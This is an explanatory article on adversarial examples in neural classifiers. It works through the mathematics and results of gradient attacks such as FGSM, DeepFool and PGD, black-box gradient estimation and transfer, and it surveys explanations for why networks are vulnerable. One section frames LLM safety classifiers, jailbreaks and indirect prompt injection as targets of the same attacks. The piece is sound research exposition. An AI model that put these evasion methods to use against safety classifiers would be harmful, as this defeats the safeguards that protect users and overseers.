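# Gradient-based adversarial examples in neural classifiers, and whether AI safety classifiers share the weakness

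## What does it mean to fool a classifier with a small change to its input?

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered so that a machine-learning model gets it wrong, although the right answer has not changed. The alteration is often tiny. An image-recognition network may give an absurd label to a photograph that a person can't tell apart from the original. A malware detector may let a harmful file through after the file's author adds a few harmless items to it. Adversarial machine learning, the study of such attacks and defences against them, began with spam filters in the early 2000s, spread to images about ten years later, and now includes the filters that companies put around chatbots.

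### Scores, margins and losses

A classifier is a model that assigns an input to one of a fixed set of labels. Consider one that looks at a handwritten digit and decides whether it is a 3 or a 7. The image measures 28 by 28 pixels, so the model receives a list of 784 numbers between 0 and 1, one for the grey level of each pixel. The simplest classifier for the job is a linear one, which multiplies every pixel by a weight, sums the products and adds a constant:

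$$g(x) = w \cdot x + b$$

Here $x$ is the list of pixels, $w$ is the list of weights and $b$ is the constant. The classifier answers "3" if the score $g(x)$ is above zero and "7" if it is below. Training searches for weights that give threes positive scores and sevens negative scores.

With more than two labels, the model computes a score for each and picks the label with the highest score. The margin is the correct label's score minus the highest score among the other labels. If an image of a 3 scores 5.1 for "3", 3.9 for "8" and less for everything else, the margin is 1.2, and an attacker changes the answer by altering the image until another label scores higher than "3". *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017), a history of the field by two of its early researchers, describes the attacker's aim as raising the highest wrong score as far above the correct one as the permitted changes allow.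 A neural network also produces a set of scores, but it replaces the single weighted sum with many layers of them, with a non-linear step after each.

The loss measures how wrong the model is on a given input. A network typically converts its scores into probabilities, and the usual loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it assigns to the correct label. The loss is about 0.1 when that probability is 0.9 and about 2.3 when it is 0.1.

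### One loss, two gradients

The loss depends on both the weights and the input, and one can compute its gradient with respect to either. The gradient is a list of derivatives, one for each weight or each input value, that show how fast the loss would rise or fall if that number alone increased slightly.

Training uses the gradient on the weights. The developer holds the images fixed and adjusts the weights, step by step, in the direction that lowers the loss. An attacker does the reverse: he holds the weights fixed, takes the gradient on the input, and adjusts the pixels in the direction that raises the loss. *Opportunities and Challenges in Deep Learning Adversarial Robustness*, a survey from 2020, writes the attacker's problem as

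$$\max_{\delta \in \Delta} \; \mathcal{L}(f(x+\delta),\, y)$$

where $\delta$ is the change to the input $x$, $\Delta$ the set of changes allowed, $f$ the model and $y$ the correct label. The same procedure, backpropagation, computes both gradients, so whoever can train a network already has the tool for attacking it.

In the linear case, the gradient of $g$ with respect to the weights is the image $x$, and its gradient with respect to the image is the list of weights $w$. The weights therefore show which pixels to darken and which to lighten, and they are the same for every image.

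In *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (first published in 2013, with an open copy posted in 2017), Biggio, Corona and colleagues ran this attack on a linear classifier that distinguished 3s from 7s. They started with a 3 that the model classified correctly and altered it in small steps. Each step added 10 grey levels of change, summed over all pixels, up to a limit of 5,000, which is 2.5 percent of the roughly 200,000 possible in an image of that size. Before the limit was reached, the classifier's score crossed zero and the label changed to 7. Even after all 500 steps, the image only weakly resembled a 7.

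### What the definition requires

An adversarial example has three parts: an altered input, a limit on the alteration, and a correct label that stays the same.

The limit on how much an attacker may change the input is called the perturbation budget. For images, it may be a maximum change to any one pixel, which permits a faint alteration everywhere, or a maximum total change, which permits a large alteration in a few places. For a spam email, it may be a number of words, because too much rewriting would remove the advertisement. Some budgets also restrict the kind of change. For example, an attacker can easily add objects to a malicious PDF but can hardly remove any without breaking the file.

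A changed input fools a classifier only if the correct label stays the same. If someone rubs out the 3 and draws a 7, a classifier that answers "7" has made no mistake. For digits, the correct label is the one a human reader would give, and for malware it depends on whether the file still does its damage. Sometimes the correct label is unclear. Biggio and colleagues also ran a version of their attack that steered the image towards genuine sevens, and it produced something between a 3 and a 7, which a reader might hesitate to label.

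The definition does not require the change to be as small as possible. Many people assume it does, which Biggio and Roli call the main misconception about the subject. A defender can easily stop an input that only just crosses the boundary by moving the threshold a little, so a real attacker would use the whole budget and aim for a confident wrong answer. The smallest successful change is still useful to researchers as a measure of how sensitive the model is.

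Adversarial examples differ from errors caused by random noise and from ordinary errors, which occur without anyone looking for them and at a rate a developer can estimate on a test set. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013), the paper that named adversarial examples, reports measurements of all three on small networks that classify handwritten digits. One network, with two hidden layers of 100 units, misclassified 1.64 percent of the test images and none of its training images. Yet for every training image the researchers found an altered version that it misclassified. The root mean square change averaged 0.058 per pixel on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 15 grey levels out of 255. Random noise of size 0.1, nearly twice as large, caused no errors on the same images, and noise of size 0.3 caused errors on 5 percent. In another demonstration, noise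 of size 1 left the digits hardly readable to a person, and the classifier still got 51 percent of them right. The direction of a change therefore matters far more than its size, and a random direction is almost never harmful.

### From spam filters to deep networks

Spam detection was among the first uses of machine learning in security, and so among the first to be attacked, according to *Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks and Defense Methods in the Cyber Security Domain* (2020). By 2004 researchers had shown that a spammer could get past a linear filter by misspelling words typical of spam and adding words typical of legitimate mail. Spammers could change fewer words by starting with those that had the largest weights. Defenders responded by making the filters' weights more even, so that a spammer had to change more words.

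Many researchers then hoped that non-linear classifiers would be safer. In 2013 Nedim Šrndić and Pavel Laskov reported that their most aggressive attack got only 0.025 percent of malicious PDFs past a non-linear detector, and they attributed this to its non-linearity. According to Biggio and Roli, the attack suited linear classifiers but was too weak for this one, so its failure did not show that the detector could withstand an attack built for it.

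The experiment by Biggio and colleagues, who included Šrndić and Laskov, was such an attack. It targeted detectors that counted about 100 kinds of keyword in a PDF, and the attacker could only add keywords. The researchers used 500 malicious and 500 harmless files, and set each detector's threshold so that it flagged 0.5 percent of the harmless ones. A linear support vector machine, a standard type of classifier older than deep learning, missed almost every malicious file after the attacker added 5 to 10 keywords to each. A non-linear one was somewhat harder to fool.

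Neural networks at first looked much more robust because their score hardly changed over large regions, so the gradient was close to zero and the attack stopped after a few steps. When the researchers added a term that pulled each file towards the harmless ones, the attack no longer stalled and succeeded far more often. This is an early case of what is now called gradient masking, in which uninformative gradients make a model look robust when it is not. *Towards Adversarial Malware Detection* (2018) credits the work with the first evidence that non-linear malware detectors can be evaded.

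Szegedy and colleagues wanted to understand what deep networks had learned, and searched for the smallest change to an image that would give it a chosen wrong label. They expected the background or the shape of the object to change visibly, according to Biggio and Roli, but the changes were almost invisible. The team tested digit classifiers, AlexNet (then a leading network for photographs) and a network with about a billion parameters trained on images from YouTube. For each network, they found an adversarial example close to every image they tried. They got AlexNet to label a varied set of pictures "ostrich". Linear classifiers failed as well, and *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), which introduced a one-step attack called the fast gradient sign method, argues against treating the weakness as specific to deep networks.

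Both groups also found that adversarial examples transfer, meaning that an input made to fool one model often fools another. Biggio and colleagues trained a substitute detector on 100 files labelled by the real detector, then attacked the substitute. The files this produced evaded the real detector almost as often as files made with full knowledge of it. Szegedy and colleagues split 60,000 training images of digits into halves and trained three networks. They trained A and B on the same half but gave them layers of different sizes. They gave C the same layers as A but trained it on the other half. The table gives the share of test images that each network misclassified after the images were altered to fool A.

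| Change to the test images | Network A | Network B | Network C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial for A, average size 0.062 | 100% | 26.2% | 5.9% |
| Random noise, size 0.06 | 2.2% | 2.6% | 2.4% |
| Adversarial for A, enlarged to size 0.1 | 100% | 98% | 43% |
| Random noise, size 0.1 | 2.6% | 2.8% | 2.7% |

At the smallest size that fooled A, the changes transferred only weakly to a network with different training data, causing an error rate of 5.9 percent, compared with 2.4 percent for noise. Transfer became a serious problem when the researchers enlarged the same changes by a little more than half. An attacker who has to rely on transfer therefore needs to make larger changes to the input.

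### What the attacker knows, and how to count

In a white-box attack, the attacker can read the model's weights and gradients. In a black-box attack, the attacker can only submit inputs and see outputs, which may be scores or just the final label. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a reference document from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, also describes a range of grey-box cases in between, such as an attacker who knows a model's design but not its weights. Withholding access to the model's internals gives modest protection. The document reports that recent black-box methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries, and attacks transferred from another model may need none. Researchers still test with white-box attacks because defenders want to know the worst case.

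The attack success rate is the share of correctly classified inputs that the model gets wrong after the attack. Robust accuracy is the share of all inputs that the model still gets right under attack. Suppose a classifier labels 950 of 1,000 images correctly and an attack makes it mislabel 570 of those, leaving 380 correct. The attack success rate is 570 out of 950, or 60 percent, and the robust accuracy is 380 out of 1,000, or 38 percent.

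Neither figure means much without the budget and the attack that produced it. Biggio and Roli recommend plotting accuracy against the budget, because the classifier that is more accurate on unmodified inputs may lose accuracy faster as the budget grows. A weak attack also makes a classifier look more robust than it is, as with the 0.025 percent figure from 2013.

### Classifiers that guard language models

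A large language model (LLM) reads and writes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A safety classifier, such as Meta's Prompt Guard or Llama Guard, is a separate model that labels text as acceptable or not before it reaches the protected LLM or the user. It can judge what the user sends (prompt classification) or what the LLM answers (response classification).

A jailbreak is a prompt that a user writes to override an LLM's safety training, so that the model answers a request it would otherwise refuse.

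In prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in outside content, such as a web page or an email, that the LLM reads during a task. The user is often the victim. Vassilev and colleagues use the term more broadly and call this form indirect prompt injection.

A safety classifier is much like the old spam filter. It sorts text into a few labels, and some of the people who write that text want it mislabeled. Vassilev and colleagues consider such detectors a useful extra layer, but warn that attackers can target them too, and that they may fail on the same inputs as the model they monitor. Text also differs from images in a way that might help the defender, because an attacker can't change a word by one percent, as they can a pixel's brightness. Do safety classifiers share the weakness of image classifiers, and are they more or less exposed to it than the language models they protect?

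## How does the gradient show which small changes will flip the answer?

An attacker can use the gradient to search for the most damaging change to an image without trying every candidate. Even if each of the 784 pixels of a handwritten digit could only go up or down by one fixed amount, there would be about $10^{236}$ combinations to try. If the model behaves like a linear one over the distance involved, a single gradient calculation gives the best combination. Neural networks are only roughly linear over that distance, so attackers usually repeat the calculation several times.

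### From the gradient to the best step

Write $\mathcal{L}(x)$ for the loss at input $x$, with the weights and the correct label fixed, and $s_i$ for entry number $i$ of the input gradient, the slope of the loss with respect to that input. If the attacker adds a small amount $\delta_i$ to each input, the loss changes by roughly the slope times the amount, summed over all inputs:

$$\mathcal{L}(x+\delta) \approx \mathcal{L}(x) + \sum_i s_i \delta_i$$

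This is the first-order expansion of the loss. It would be exact if the slopes stayed constant from $x$ to $x+\delta$. In practice they vary, and the true change in the loss depends on their average along the path. *Adversarial LassoNet* (2026), a paper on selecting input features that stay reliable under attack, uses this fact to bound the error. If the gradient changes by at most $K$ per unit of distance, the error for an input change of length $r$ is at most $Kr^2/2$. Halving the input change halves the predicted rise in the loss but cuts the error bound to a quarter, so the approximation improves as the input change gets smaller.

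Now suppose the budget allows every input to move by at most $\epsilon$. Each term in the sum involves only one input, so the attacker can choose the changes one at a time. Where the slope is positive, he raises the input by the full $\epsilon$, and where it is negative, he lowers it by the full $\epsilon$. Either way the term contributes $\epsilon |s_i|$, which is the most it can. Together, the best change and the rise it produces are

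$$\delta = \epsilon \, \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x \mathcal{L}), \qquad \text{rise in loss} \approx \epsilon \sum_i |s_i|$$

For example, suppose three inputs have slopes 3, −1 and 0.5, and $\epsilon$ is 0.1. The change that raises the loss most is +0.1, −0.1, +0.1, which raises it by about 0.3 + 0.1 + 0.05 = 0.45. The third input moves as far as the first, although it affects the loss much less, because $\epsilon$ limits each input separately.

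The best step depends on how the change is limited. If the limit $\epsilon$ applies to the Euclidean length of the whole change (the square root of the summed squares), the best step moves each input in proportion to its slope, and the loss rises by $\epsilon$ times the Euclidean length of the gradient. In *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018) state the general rule that every way of measuring the change has a matching way of measuring the gradient, called the dual norm, and that the loss rises by $\epsilon$ times the gradient's size in that norm. When the limit applies to each input separately, the dual norm is the sum of the absolute values of the slopes.

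### The fast gradient sign method

The step $\epsilon \, \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x \mathcal{L})$ is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. It needs one gradient, which takes about as much computation as one training step on the same image.

For a linear classifier with two labels, FGSM finds the most damaging change within the budget exactly, not approximately. This is because the loss always rises as the score moves the wrong way, and no change within the budget moves the score further than the sign step. The researchers tested this case with a classifier that told 3s from 7s in MNIST, the standard collection of handwritten digits. It misclassified 1.6 percent of unmodified images, and 99 percent after an FGSM step of 0.25 on a pixel scale from 0 to 1.

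They then tried models with ten labels. Softmax regression is a linear classifier with one weighted sum per label, and maxout networks are a type of deep network. CIFAR-10 contains small colour photographs in ten classes, such as frogs and trucks.

| Model | Images | $\epsilon$ | Error rate after FGSM | Average confidence in the wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax regression | MNIST | 0.25 | 99.9% | 79.3% |
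| Maxout network | MNIST | 0.25 | 89.4% | 97.6% |
| Convolutional maxout network | CIFAR-10 | 0.1 | 87.15% | 96.6% |

A change of 0.25 per pixel is easy to see. The researchers defended it by arguing that each pixel of an MNIST image essentially records ink or no ink, and people can still read the altered digits easily. The 0.1 for CIFAR-10 applies to rescaled pixel values, so the two figures aren't directly comparable. A much smaller $\epsilon$ of 0.007 was enough to change the label that GoogLeNet, a leading network of the time, gave to a photograph. That value corresponds to the smallest difference in brightness that an ordinary image file can store.

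### Why many tiny changes add up

Consider a linear score with 10,000 inputs, in which every weight is either +0.01 or −0.01. The attacker may move each input by 0.01. If he raises the inputs with positive weights and lowers those with negative weights, every input adds 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001 to the score, and together they shift it by

$$10{,}000 \times 0.0001 = 1.0$$

If he chooses the signs at random, about half of the contributions push the score up and half push it down, so most of them cancel. A sum of $n$ random contributions of equal size typically grows as $\sqrt{n}$, so the shift is about 100 × 0.0001 = 0.01. The deliberate change shifts the score 100 times as far as random noise of the same size, and this ratio is the square root of the number of inputs. To match the deliberate change by luck, the shift from random noise would have to be 100 standard deviations from its average.

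A shift of 1.0 is as large as a typical score. An ordinary input with values of around +1 or −1, unrelated to the weights, produces a score of typical size $\sqrt{10{,}000} \times 0.01 = 1$. The attacker's change shifts the score by that much even though it is only a hundredth as large as the input in every position.

### Do larger images make a classifier weaker?

With four times as many inputs and weights of the same size, the worst-case shift would be 4.0. The linear argument in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* runs this way and predicts damage in proportion to the number of inputs. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues point out that weights don't stay the same size. Before training, developers set the weights of a unit to random values that get smaller as the unit has more inputs, typically in proportion to $1/\sqrt{d}$ for $d$ inputs, so that signals neither grow nor die out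 from layer to layer. With 40,000 inputs, the weights in the example would be 0.005, and the shift would be

$$40{,}000 \times 0.005 \times 0.01 = 2.0$$

Damage therefore grows as $\sqrt{d}$, which means that an image twice as wide and twice as high is twice as exposed.

They proved the same growth for deep networks, almost regardless of how the layers are arranged. The proof covers networks built from rectified linear units (ReLUs), which pass on positive signals unchanged and replace negative ones with zero. It assumes that these units block half of their inputs, independently of the weights. It also assumes that the weights are random and uncorrelated, with an average of zero and a variance of 2 divided by the number of inputs to the unit. For budgets other than Euclidean length, every pixel must also connect to the output through a similar set of paths. These conditions describe a network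 before training, and they exclude residual networks, in which a layer's input is added to its output.

The team therefore tested whether the result still holds after training. They enlarged CIFAR-10 images from 32 pixels per side to 64, 128 and 256 by copying pixels, and trained similar networks with equal numbers of parameters on each size. After training, the summed absolute gradient still grew in proportion to $\sqrt{d}$, and so did the networks' vulnerability to attacks of 0.08 percent of the pixel range. Accuracy on unmodified images did not depend on size. Training on attacked images weakened the link between size and vulnerability, but accuracy began to fall at about the point where the link disappeared. In a second experiment, the team shrank about 80,000 photographs of 256 by 256 pixels and found much the same dependence on size.

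Still, a classifier does not have to become more vulnerable as its input grows. Suppose an image is enlarged by replacing each pixel with four copies. A linear classifier could give each copy a quarter of the original weight. Its score would stay the same, as would the sum of its absolute weights and therefore its exposure. *Batch Normalization is a Cause of Adversarial Vulnerability* (2019) reports a test close to this case, with a single linear layer and MNIST digits enlarged from 28 pixels per side. Ordinary training made the larger versions more vulnerable. Weight decay, a penalty on large weights during training, removed the effect. At 112 pixels per side, the accuracy ratio used to measure it was 1.00 with the penalty and 0.10 without. The growth with $\sqrt{d}$ is best attributed to standard initialization and training, and a developer can at least partly correct it.

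### How far away is the nearest mistake?

The same expansion gives an estimate of the smallest change that succeeds. Take the margin $m(x)$, which reaches zero when the answer flips, in place of the loss. With a limit of $\epsilon$ per input, the attacker can lower the margin by about $\epsilon$ times the sum of the absolute values of its gradient, so he needs

$$\epsilon_{\min} \approx \frac{m(x)}{\sum_i |\partial m / \partial x_i|}$$

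In the example with 10,000 inputs, the absolute weights sum to 100, so changing each input by 0.005 flips the answer when the margin is 0.5. If the limit is on the Euclidean length of the change, the smallest change that flips the answer has a length equal to the margin divided by the Euclidean length of the gradient. The gradient's length is 1 here, so the smallest change has length 0.5, and it is the same change of 0.005 per input.

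A large margin alone therefore does not protect a classifier, because the change an attacker needs depends on the margin relative to how steeply it falls as the input changes. If a developer multiplies all the scores by ten, every margin grows tenfold, but so does its gradient, and the attacker needs exactly the same change.

With several labels, the easiest wrong answer to reach may not be the one with the second-highest score. Suppose an image of a 3 has a score gap of 1.2 to "8" and 2.0 to "5", and the absolute values of the gradient entries sum to 60 for the first gap and 200 for the second. The attacker must change each pixel by 0.02 to reach "8" but only by 0.01 to reach "5".

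DeepFool (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) applies the rule repeatedly. At each step, it computes the ratio for every rival label, makes the change that would reach the closest boundary if the scores were linear, and recomputes the gradients at the new point. Once the label changes, it enlarges the total change by 2 percent to make sure that the image is across the boundary. To fool GoogLeNet, DeepFool needed changes with an average length of 0.19 percent of the image's own length, compared with 4.7 percent for FGSM. Part of the difference arises because the comparison measured Euclidean length, although FGSM is designed for a per-pixel limit, and used a single $\epsilon$ large enough to fool the network on 90 percent of the images. But a single step in a fixed direction can also miss a nearby boundary, and Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found that on some datasets FGSM could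 not fool the network on every image however large they made $\epsilon$.

### Where the straight line stops

A ReLU network is piecewise linear. While every unit stays on the same side of zero, the network computes a single weighted sum of its inputs, and its gradient is constant. When a change to the input switches a unit on or off, the weights in that sum change, and so does the gradient.

Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019), in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, illustrate this with a toy network for loans. One of its outputs, a score for approval, is

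$$\max(0,\ \text{income} - 1.7 \times \text{age} + 3)$$

with income in thousands of dollars. For a 20-year-old who earns 30, the expression inside the brackets is −1, so the score is zero, and it remains zero if age or income changes slightly. The gradient is zero as well, and an attacker who wants to raise the score learns nothing from it. If the applicant's age and income rise steadily to 30 and 50, the unit switches on after a third of the way, and from there every extra thousand dollars adds 1 to the score.

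Real networks have many such switches. Sotoudeh and Thakur developed a method that finds all of them along a straight line between two inputs. Between an all-black image and a CIFAR-10 test image, they counted on average about 2,600 linear pieces for the smallest of three networks and 14,000 for the largest. They also found that along the line from a test image to a version that FGSM had successfully altered, the gradient differed from its value at the test image by more than 250 percent on average.

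FGSM can succeed despite its poor forecast of the loss because it only needs a direction in which the loss keeps rising, and a direction can remain useful even when the slope along it changes severalfold. Small budgets also help. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues attacked networks on CIFAR-10 with changes of 0.5 percent of the pixel range. They found that the average size of a network's gradient almost completely determined how often the attack succeeded, regardless of which of several training methods they had used. At that scale, the first-order term accounts for most of the damage.

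Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020) note in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* that FGSM is guaranteed to find the best change only if the gradient is the same throughout the budget. They followed a network as it trained on images altered by FGSM. After about 23 passes through the data, its accuracy against FGSM suddenly jumped from 43.5 to 86.7 percent, while its accuracy against an attack with many small steps fell from 40.1 percent to zero. Adversarial examples still existed within the budget for every image, but the network had become so sharply curved around the images that the gradient at the starting point no longer showed which small changes would flip the answer.

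Qin, Martens and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization*, measured this curvature as the largest gap between the true loss and the first-order forecast within a budget of 8 out of 255 brightness levels. The gap was around 10 for networks trained against attacks of one or two steps, and around 0.1 for networks trained against attacks of four or more. A loss of 10 means that the model gives the correct label a probability of about 1 in 22,000, so the forecast error in the first group could be as large as the difference in loss between a confident right answer and a confident wrong one.

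### Many small steps

The remedy is to take a short step, compute the gradient again at the new point, and continue. According to *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016), FGSM was meant to be fast rather than optimal, and a version with repeated steps gave better results. The standard form today is projected gradient descent, or PGD, which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made the usual test of robustness. Each step is

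$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\left(x^t + \alpha \, \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x \mathcal{L}(x^t))\right)$$

where $x^t$ is the image after $t$ steps, $\alpha$ is the step size and $\Pi$ is the projection, which returns the image to the nearest point within the budget. (The name says descent although the loss goes up, because raising the loss is the same as descending on its negative.) With a limit per pixel, the projection simply clips each pixel that has moved too far.

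Suppose a pixel starts at 0.50, with a budget of 0.03 and a step size of 0.01. After three upward steps it reaches 0.53. A fourth would take it to 0.54, so the projection returns it to 0.53. If the slope for this pixel then changes sign because the rest of the image has changed, the next step lowers it to 0.52. FGSM cannot make this correction because it takes only one step. Attackers also run the search several times from random starting points within the budget, in case one start leads to a poor result.

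An attack that searches longer causes more errors. Mądry and colleagues tested a CIFAR-10 network that they had trained to resist attack, allowing each pixel value to change by at most 8 brightness levels. The network classified 87.3 percent of unmodified images correctly, 56.1 percent after FGSM, 50.0 percent after PGD with 7 steps and 45.8 percent after PGD with 20 steps.

PGD isn't guaranteed to find the worst possible change. Finding it exactly is NP-hard, which means that no efficient general method is known. For a few test images, Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points each. The runs ended at changes that were far apart, but the final losses were nearly the same. Some of the changes even pointed against the gradient at the original image, so a single gradient step could not have found them. From these experiments, the researchers conjectured that no other attack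 relying on gradients alone would do much better, though they acknowledged that a much worse change could exist where gradients don't lead.

### Attacking without gradients

An attacker who can't read the weights can still estimate the gradient if the model returns its scores. He raises one input by a small amount $h$, lowers it by the same amount, and compares the losses:

$$s_i \approx \frac{\mathcal{L}(x + h e_i) - \mathcal{L}(x - h e_i)}{2h}$$

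Here $e_i$ is a change of 1 in input $i$ and none in the others. This method takes two queries per input, or 1,568 for one gradient of an MNIST digit and about 300,000 for a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels. The attacker can use fewer queries by changing all the pixels at once in a random pattern. Two queries then give the slope along that pattern, and an average of many patterns, each weighted by its slope, approximates the gradient. If the model returns only its final label, most small changes don't alter it, so the attacker has to search near the boundary, where the label flips.

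Alternatively, the attacker can make images on a substitute model and rely on transfer. How well this works depends on how closely the substitute resembles the target. Mądry and colleagues tested this on their resistant CIFAR-10 network, using PGD with 7 steps. Images made with the network's own gradients cut its accuracy from 87.3 to 50.0 percent. Images made on a second network, trained separately but in the same way, cut it to 64.2 percent. Images made on a network of the same design with ordinary training cut it only to 86.0 percent.

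## Why do trained networks have this weakness?

An attacker can use the gradient to find a small change that makes a network misclassify an image, but the gradient doesn't explain why such a change exists for almost every image the network classifies correctly. Researchers have proposed several explanations, but Gorton and Lewis (2025) write in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* that there is no consensus on the mechanism. *On Adversarial Vulnerability of Vision-Language Models* (2026) still lists linearity, fragile patterns in the data and high-dimensional geometry as possible explanations. If the cause were peculiar to images, text classifiers might escape the weakness, but if it comes from fitting any classifier to a limited set of examples, they probably share it.

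### Are networks too linear?

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* argues that deep networks have this weakness because they are too linear. Many researchers had at first blamed the networks' extreme non-linearity. Developers choose ReLUs and similar units because nearly linear models are easier to train, and they tune networks with smoother units to stay where the response is almost a straight line. Such networks would then fail for the same reason as the linear classifier with 10,000 inputs, in which many tiny changes added up to a large one. The success of FGSM, which treats the network as linear, supports this view, as does the fact that adversarial examples also fool plain linear classifiers.

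Sotoudeh and Thakur tested the linear explanation's assumption that a network is linear around an image. They found that the line between an image and its FGSM version crossed many of the network's linear pieces, typically more than a line of equal length in a random direction (the median ratio for ordinary networks was 1.36). If the assumption held, the image and its FGSM version would lie on the same piece. Networks trained to resist attacks had up to five times fewer pieces over the same distance, which makes them more linear than ordinary networks, whereas the linear explanation implies they should be less linear.

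The strict version of the linearity explanation therefore fails, but a looser version holds because an attacker needs only a direction in which the loss keeps rising. Linearity still doesn't explain why training spreads the weight over thousands of weak inputs, since a linear classifier can be robust if it relies on a few strong ones. The argument applies to any model with many inputs, pixels or not, as long as the attacker can change most of them slightly.

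### Fragile patterns in the data

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argue in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that the weakness comes from the data. Training rewards a classifier only for accuracy, so the classifier will use any pattern that predicts the label, including patterns that people can't see.

To make this precise for two labels, $y = +1$ and $y = -1$, they define a feature as any function $f$ that turns an image into a number. A feature is useful if it agrees with the label on average, and robustly useful if it still does so after the worst change within the budget:

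$$\mathbb{E}[\,y f(x)\,] > 0, \qquad \mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{\delta \in \Delta} \, y f(x+\delta)\Big] > 0$$

A fragile feature, which they call non-robust, meets the first condition but not the second. They tested whether such features exist in real photographs.

1. They trained an ordinary network on CIFAR-10.
2. They gave every training image a new label. In one version they drew it at random, and in the other they used a fixed rule that replaced each class with the next one in the list.
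3. They used PGD to alter each image so that the network would give the new label. The change had a Euclidean length of at most 0.5, which averages about 2 brightness levels out of 255 for each colour value.
4. They trained a fresh network on the altered images and new labels. To a person, this training set looks like ordinary photographs with wrong labels.
5. They tested the fresh network on unaltered test images with their true labels.

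They repeated the experiment on Restricted ImageNet, a set of larger photographs in nine broad classes such as dogs and insects. The table shows accuracy on the unaltered test images.

| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered images, random new labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered images, new labels by fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

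Random guessing would score 10 percent on CIFAR-10. Under the fixed rule, a network that relied on what people see would label every frog as the next class and score close to zero. The 43.7 percent accuracy must come from the small alterations, so PGD had added patterns to the images that do help identify the new class.

Ilyas and colleagues also tried to remove the fragile features from the training images. They used a network that had undergone adversarial training (training on attacked images). For each training image, they altered an unrelated photograph until the network's last hidden layer responded to it as it did to the training image. A classifier trained in the ordinary way on the resulting images kept 48.2 percent accuracy under attacks of length 0.25, compared with 4.5 percent for one trained the same way on the original images. When they built the images from an ordinary network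 instead, accuracy under attack was 0.8 percent. Changing only the training data can therefore give a classifier some robustness.

Fragile features would also explain transfer, since networks that learn from similar photographs should pick up similar patterns. The researchers trained five network designs on the relabelled images. Adversarial examples from the original network most often fooled the designs that learned most from these images.

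In the random version of the experiment, part of the 63.3 percent score may not come from fragile patterns. Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, suspected that PGD had also added faint traces of robust features, and trained a linear classifier that could use only ten such features. This classifier scored 23.5 percent with the random labels. With the fixed rule it scored 6.8 percent, which is worse than guessing, so these traces don't explain the result for that version.

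*Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too* (Nakkiran, 2019) raised a more serious objection by constructing adversarial examples that exploit errors peculiar to one network and contain no useful patterns. The method modifies PGD so that each step pushes the image towards the wrong label on the target network while keeping it correctly classified by ten other networks. With a limit of 8 brightness levels per pixel, these examples fooled the target 98.6 percent of the time but a newly trained network only 0.8 percent of the time. For ordinary PGD, the figures were 99.6 and 52.1 percent. Nakkiran then repeated the fixed-rule experiment. The fresh network scored 23.7 percent on true labels when it learned from ordinary PGD images and 2.5 percent when it learned from the new examples.

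Ilyas and colleagues replied that they had never claimed fragile features were the only cause. They also used Nakkiran's result to answer another criticism, discussed in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, that the new network merely copies the first one. They argued that if any set of images labelled by the first network were enough to copy it, training on Nakkiran's images should have produced a copy too.

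Both kinds of adversarial example exist, so a developer who fixed every error peculiar to their network would still have to deal with fragile features. Examples that exploit fragile features are also more useful to an attacker who has no access to the target, because they transfer between networks. The definition of a fragile feature isn't specific to images, but all these experiments used photographs. The explanation would cover text only if collections of text also contained fragile patterns.

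### Does accuracy cost robustness?

If fragile features help a classifier, giving them up should make it less accurate. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, proved that this must happen for a simple artificial dataset. The label $y$ is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the inputs are

$$x_1 = \begin{cases} +y & \text{with probability } 0.95 \\ -y & \text{with probability } 0.05 \end{cases} \qquad x_2, \dots, x_{d+1} \sim \mathcal{N}(\eta y, 1)$$

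The first input predicts the label correctly 95 percent of the time. Each of the other $d$ inputs is a random number whose mean is shifted very slightly towards the label.

With $d = 10{,}000$ and $\eta = 0.03$, a single weak input has the correct sign about 51 percent of the time. But the average of all 10,000 has a mean of $0.03y$ and a standard deviation of 0.01, so its sign is correct 99.87 percent of the time. Training for accuracy therefore favours the weak inputs.

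Suppose an attacker can change every input by up to 0.06. He moves each weak input by 0.06 against the label. The mean of their average becomes $-0.03y$, and the classifier that relies on this average is right only 0.13 percent of the time. The first input is either +1 or −1, so a change of 0.06 can't reverse its sign, and a classifier that uses this input alone keeps its 95 percent accuracy.

Combining the two doesn't avoid the problem. Suppose a classifier is 99 percent accurate. Even if all its errors fall in the 5 percent of cases where the strong clue is wrong, it must follow the weak inputs in at least four-fifths of those cases. After the attack, a normal case looks exactly like one of these contradictory cases with the opposite label, so the classifier follows the weak inputs just as often, and they are now wrong. It can be right in at most a fifth of the 95 percent of cases that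 are normal, which is 19 percent of all cases. In general, an error rate of $\delta$ on unmodified inputs limits robust accuracy to $19\delta$, so a classifier with 96 percent accuracy can have at most 76 percent robust accuracy. More training data would not raise this limit, because it comes from the distribution itself.

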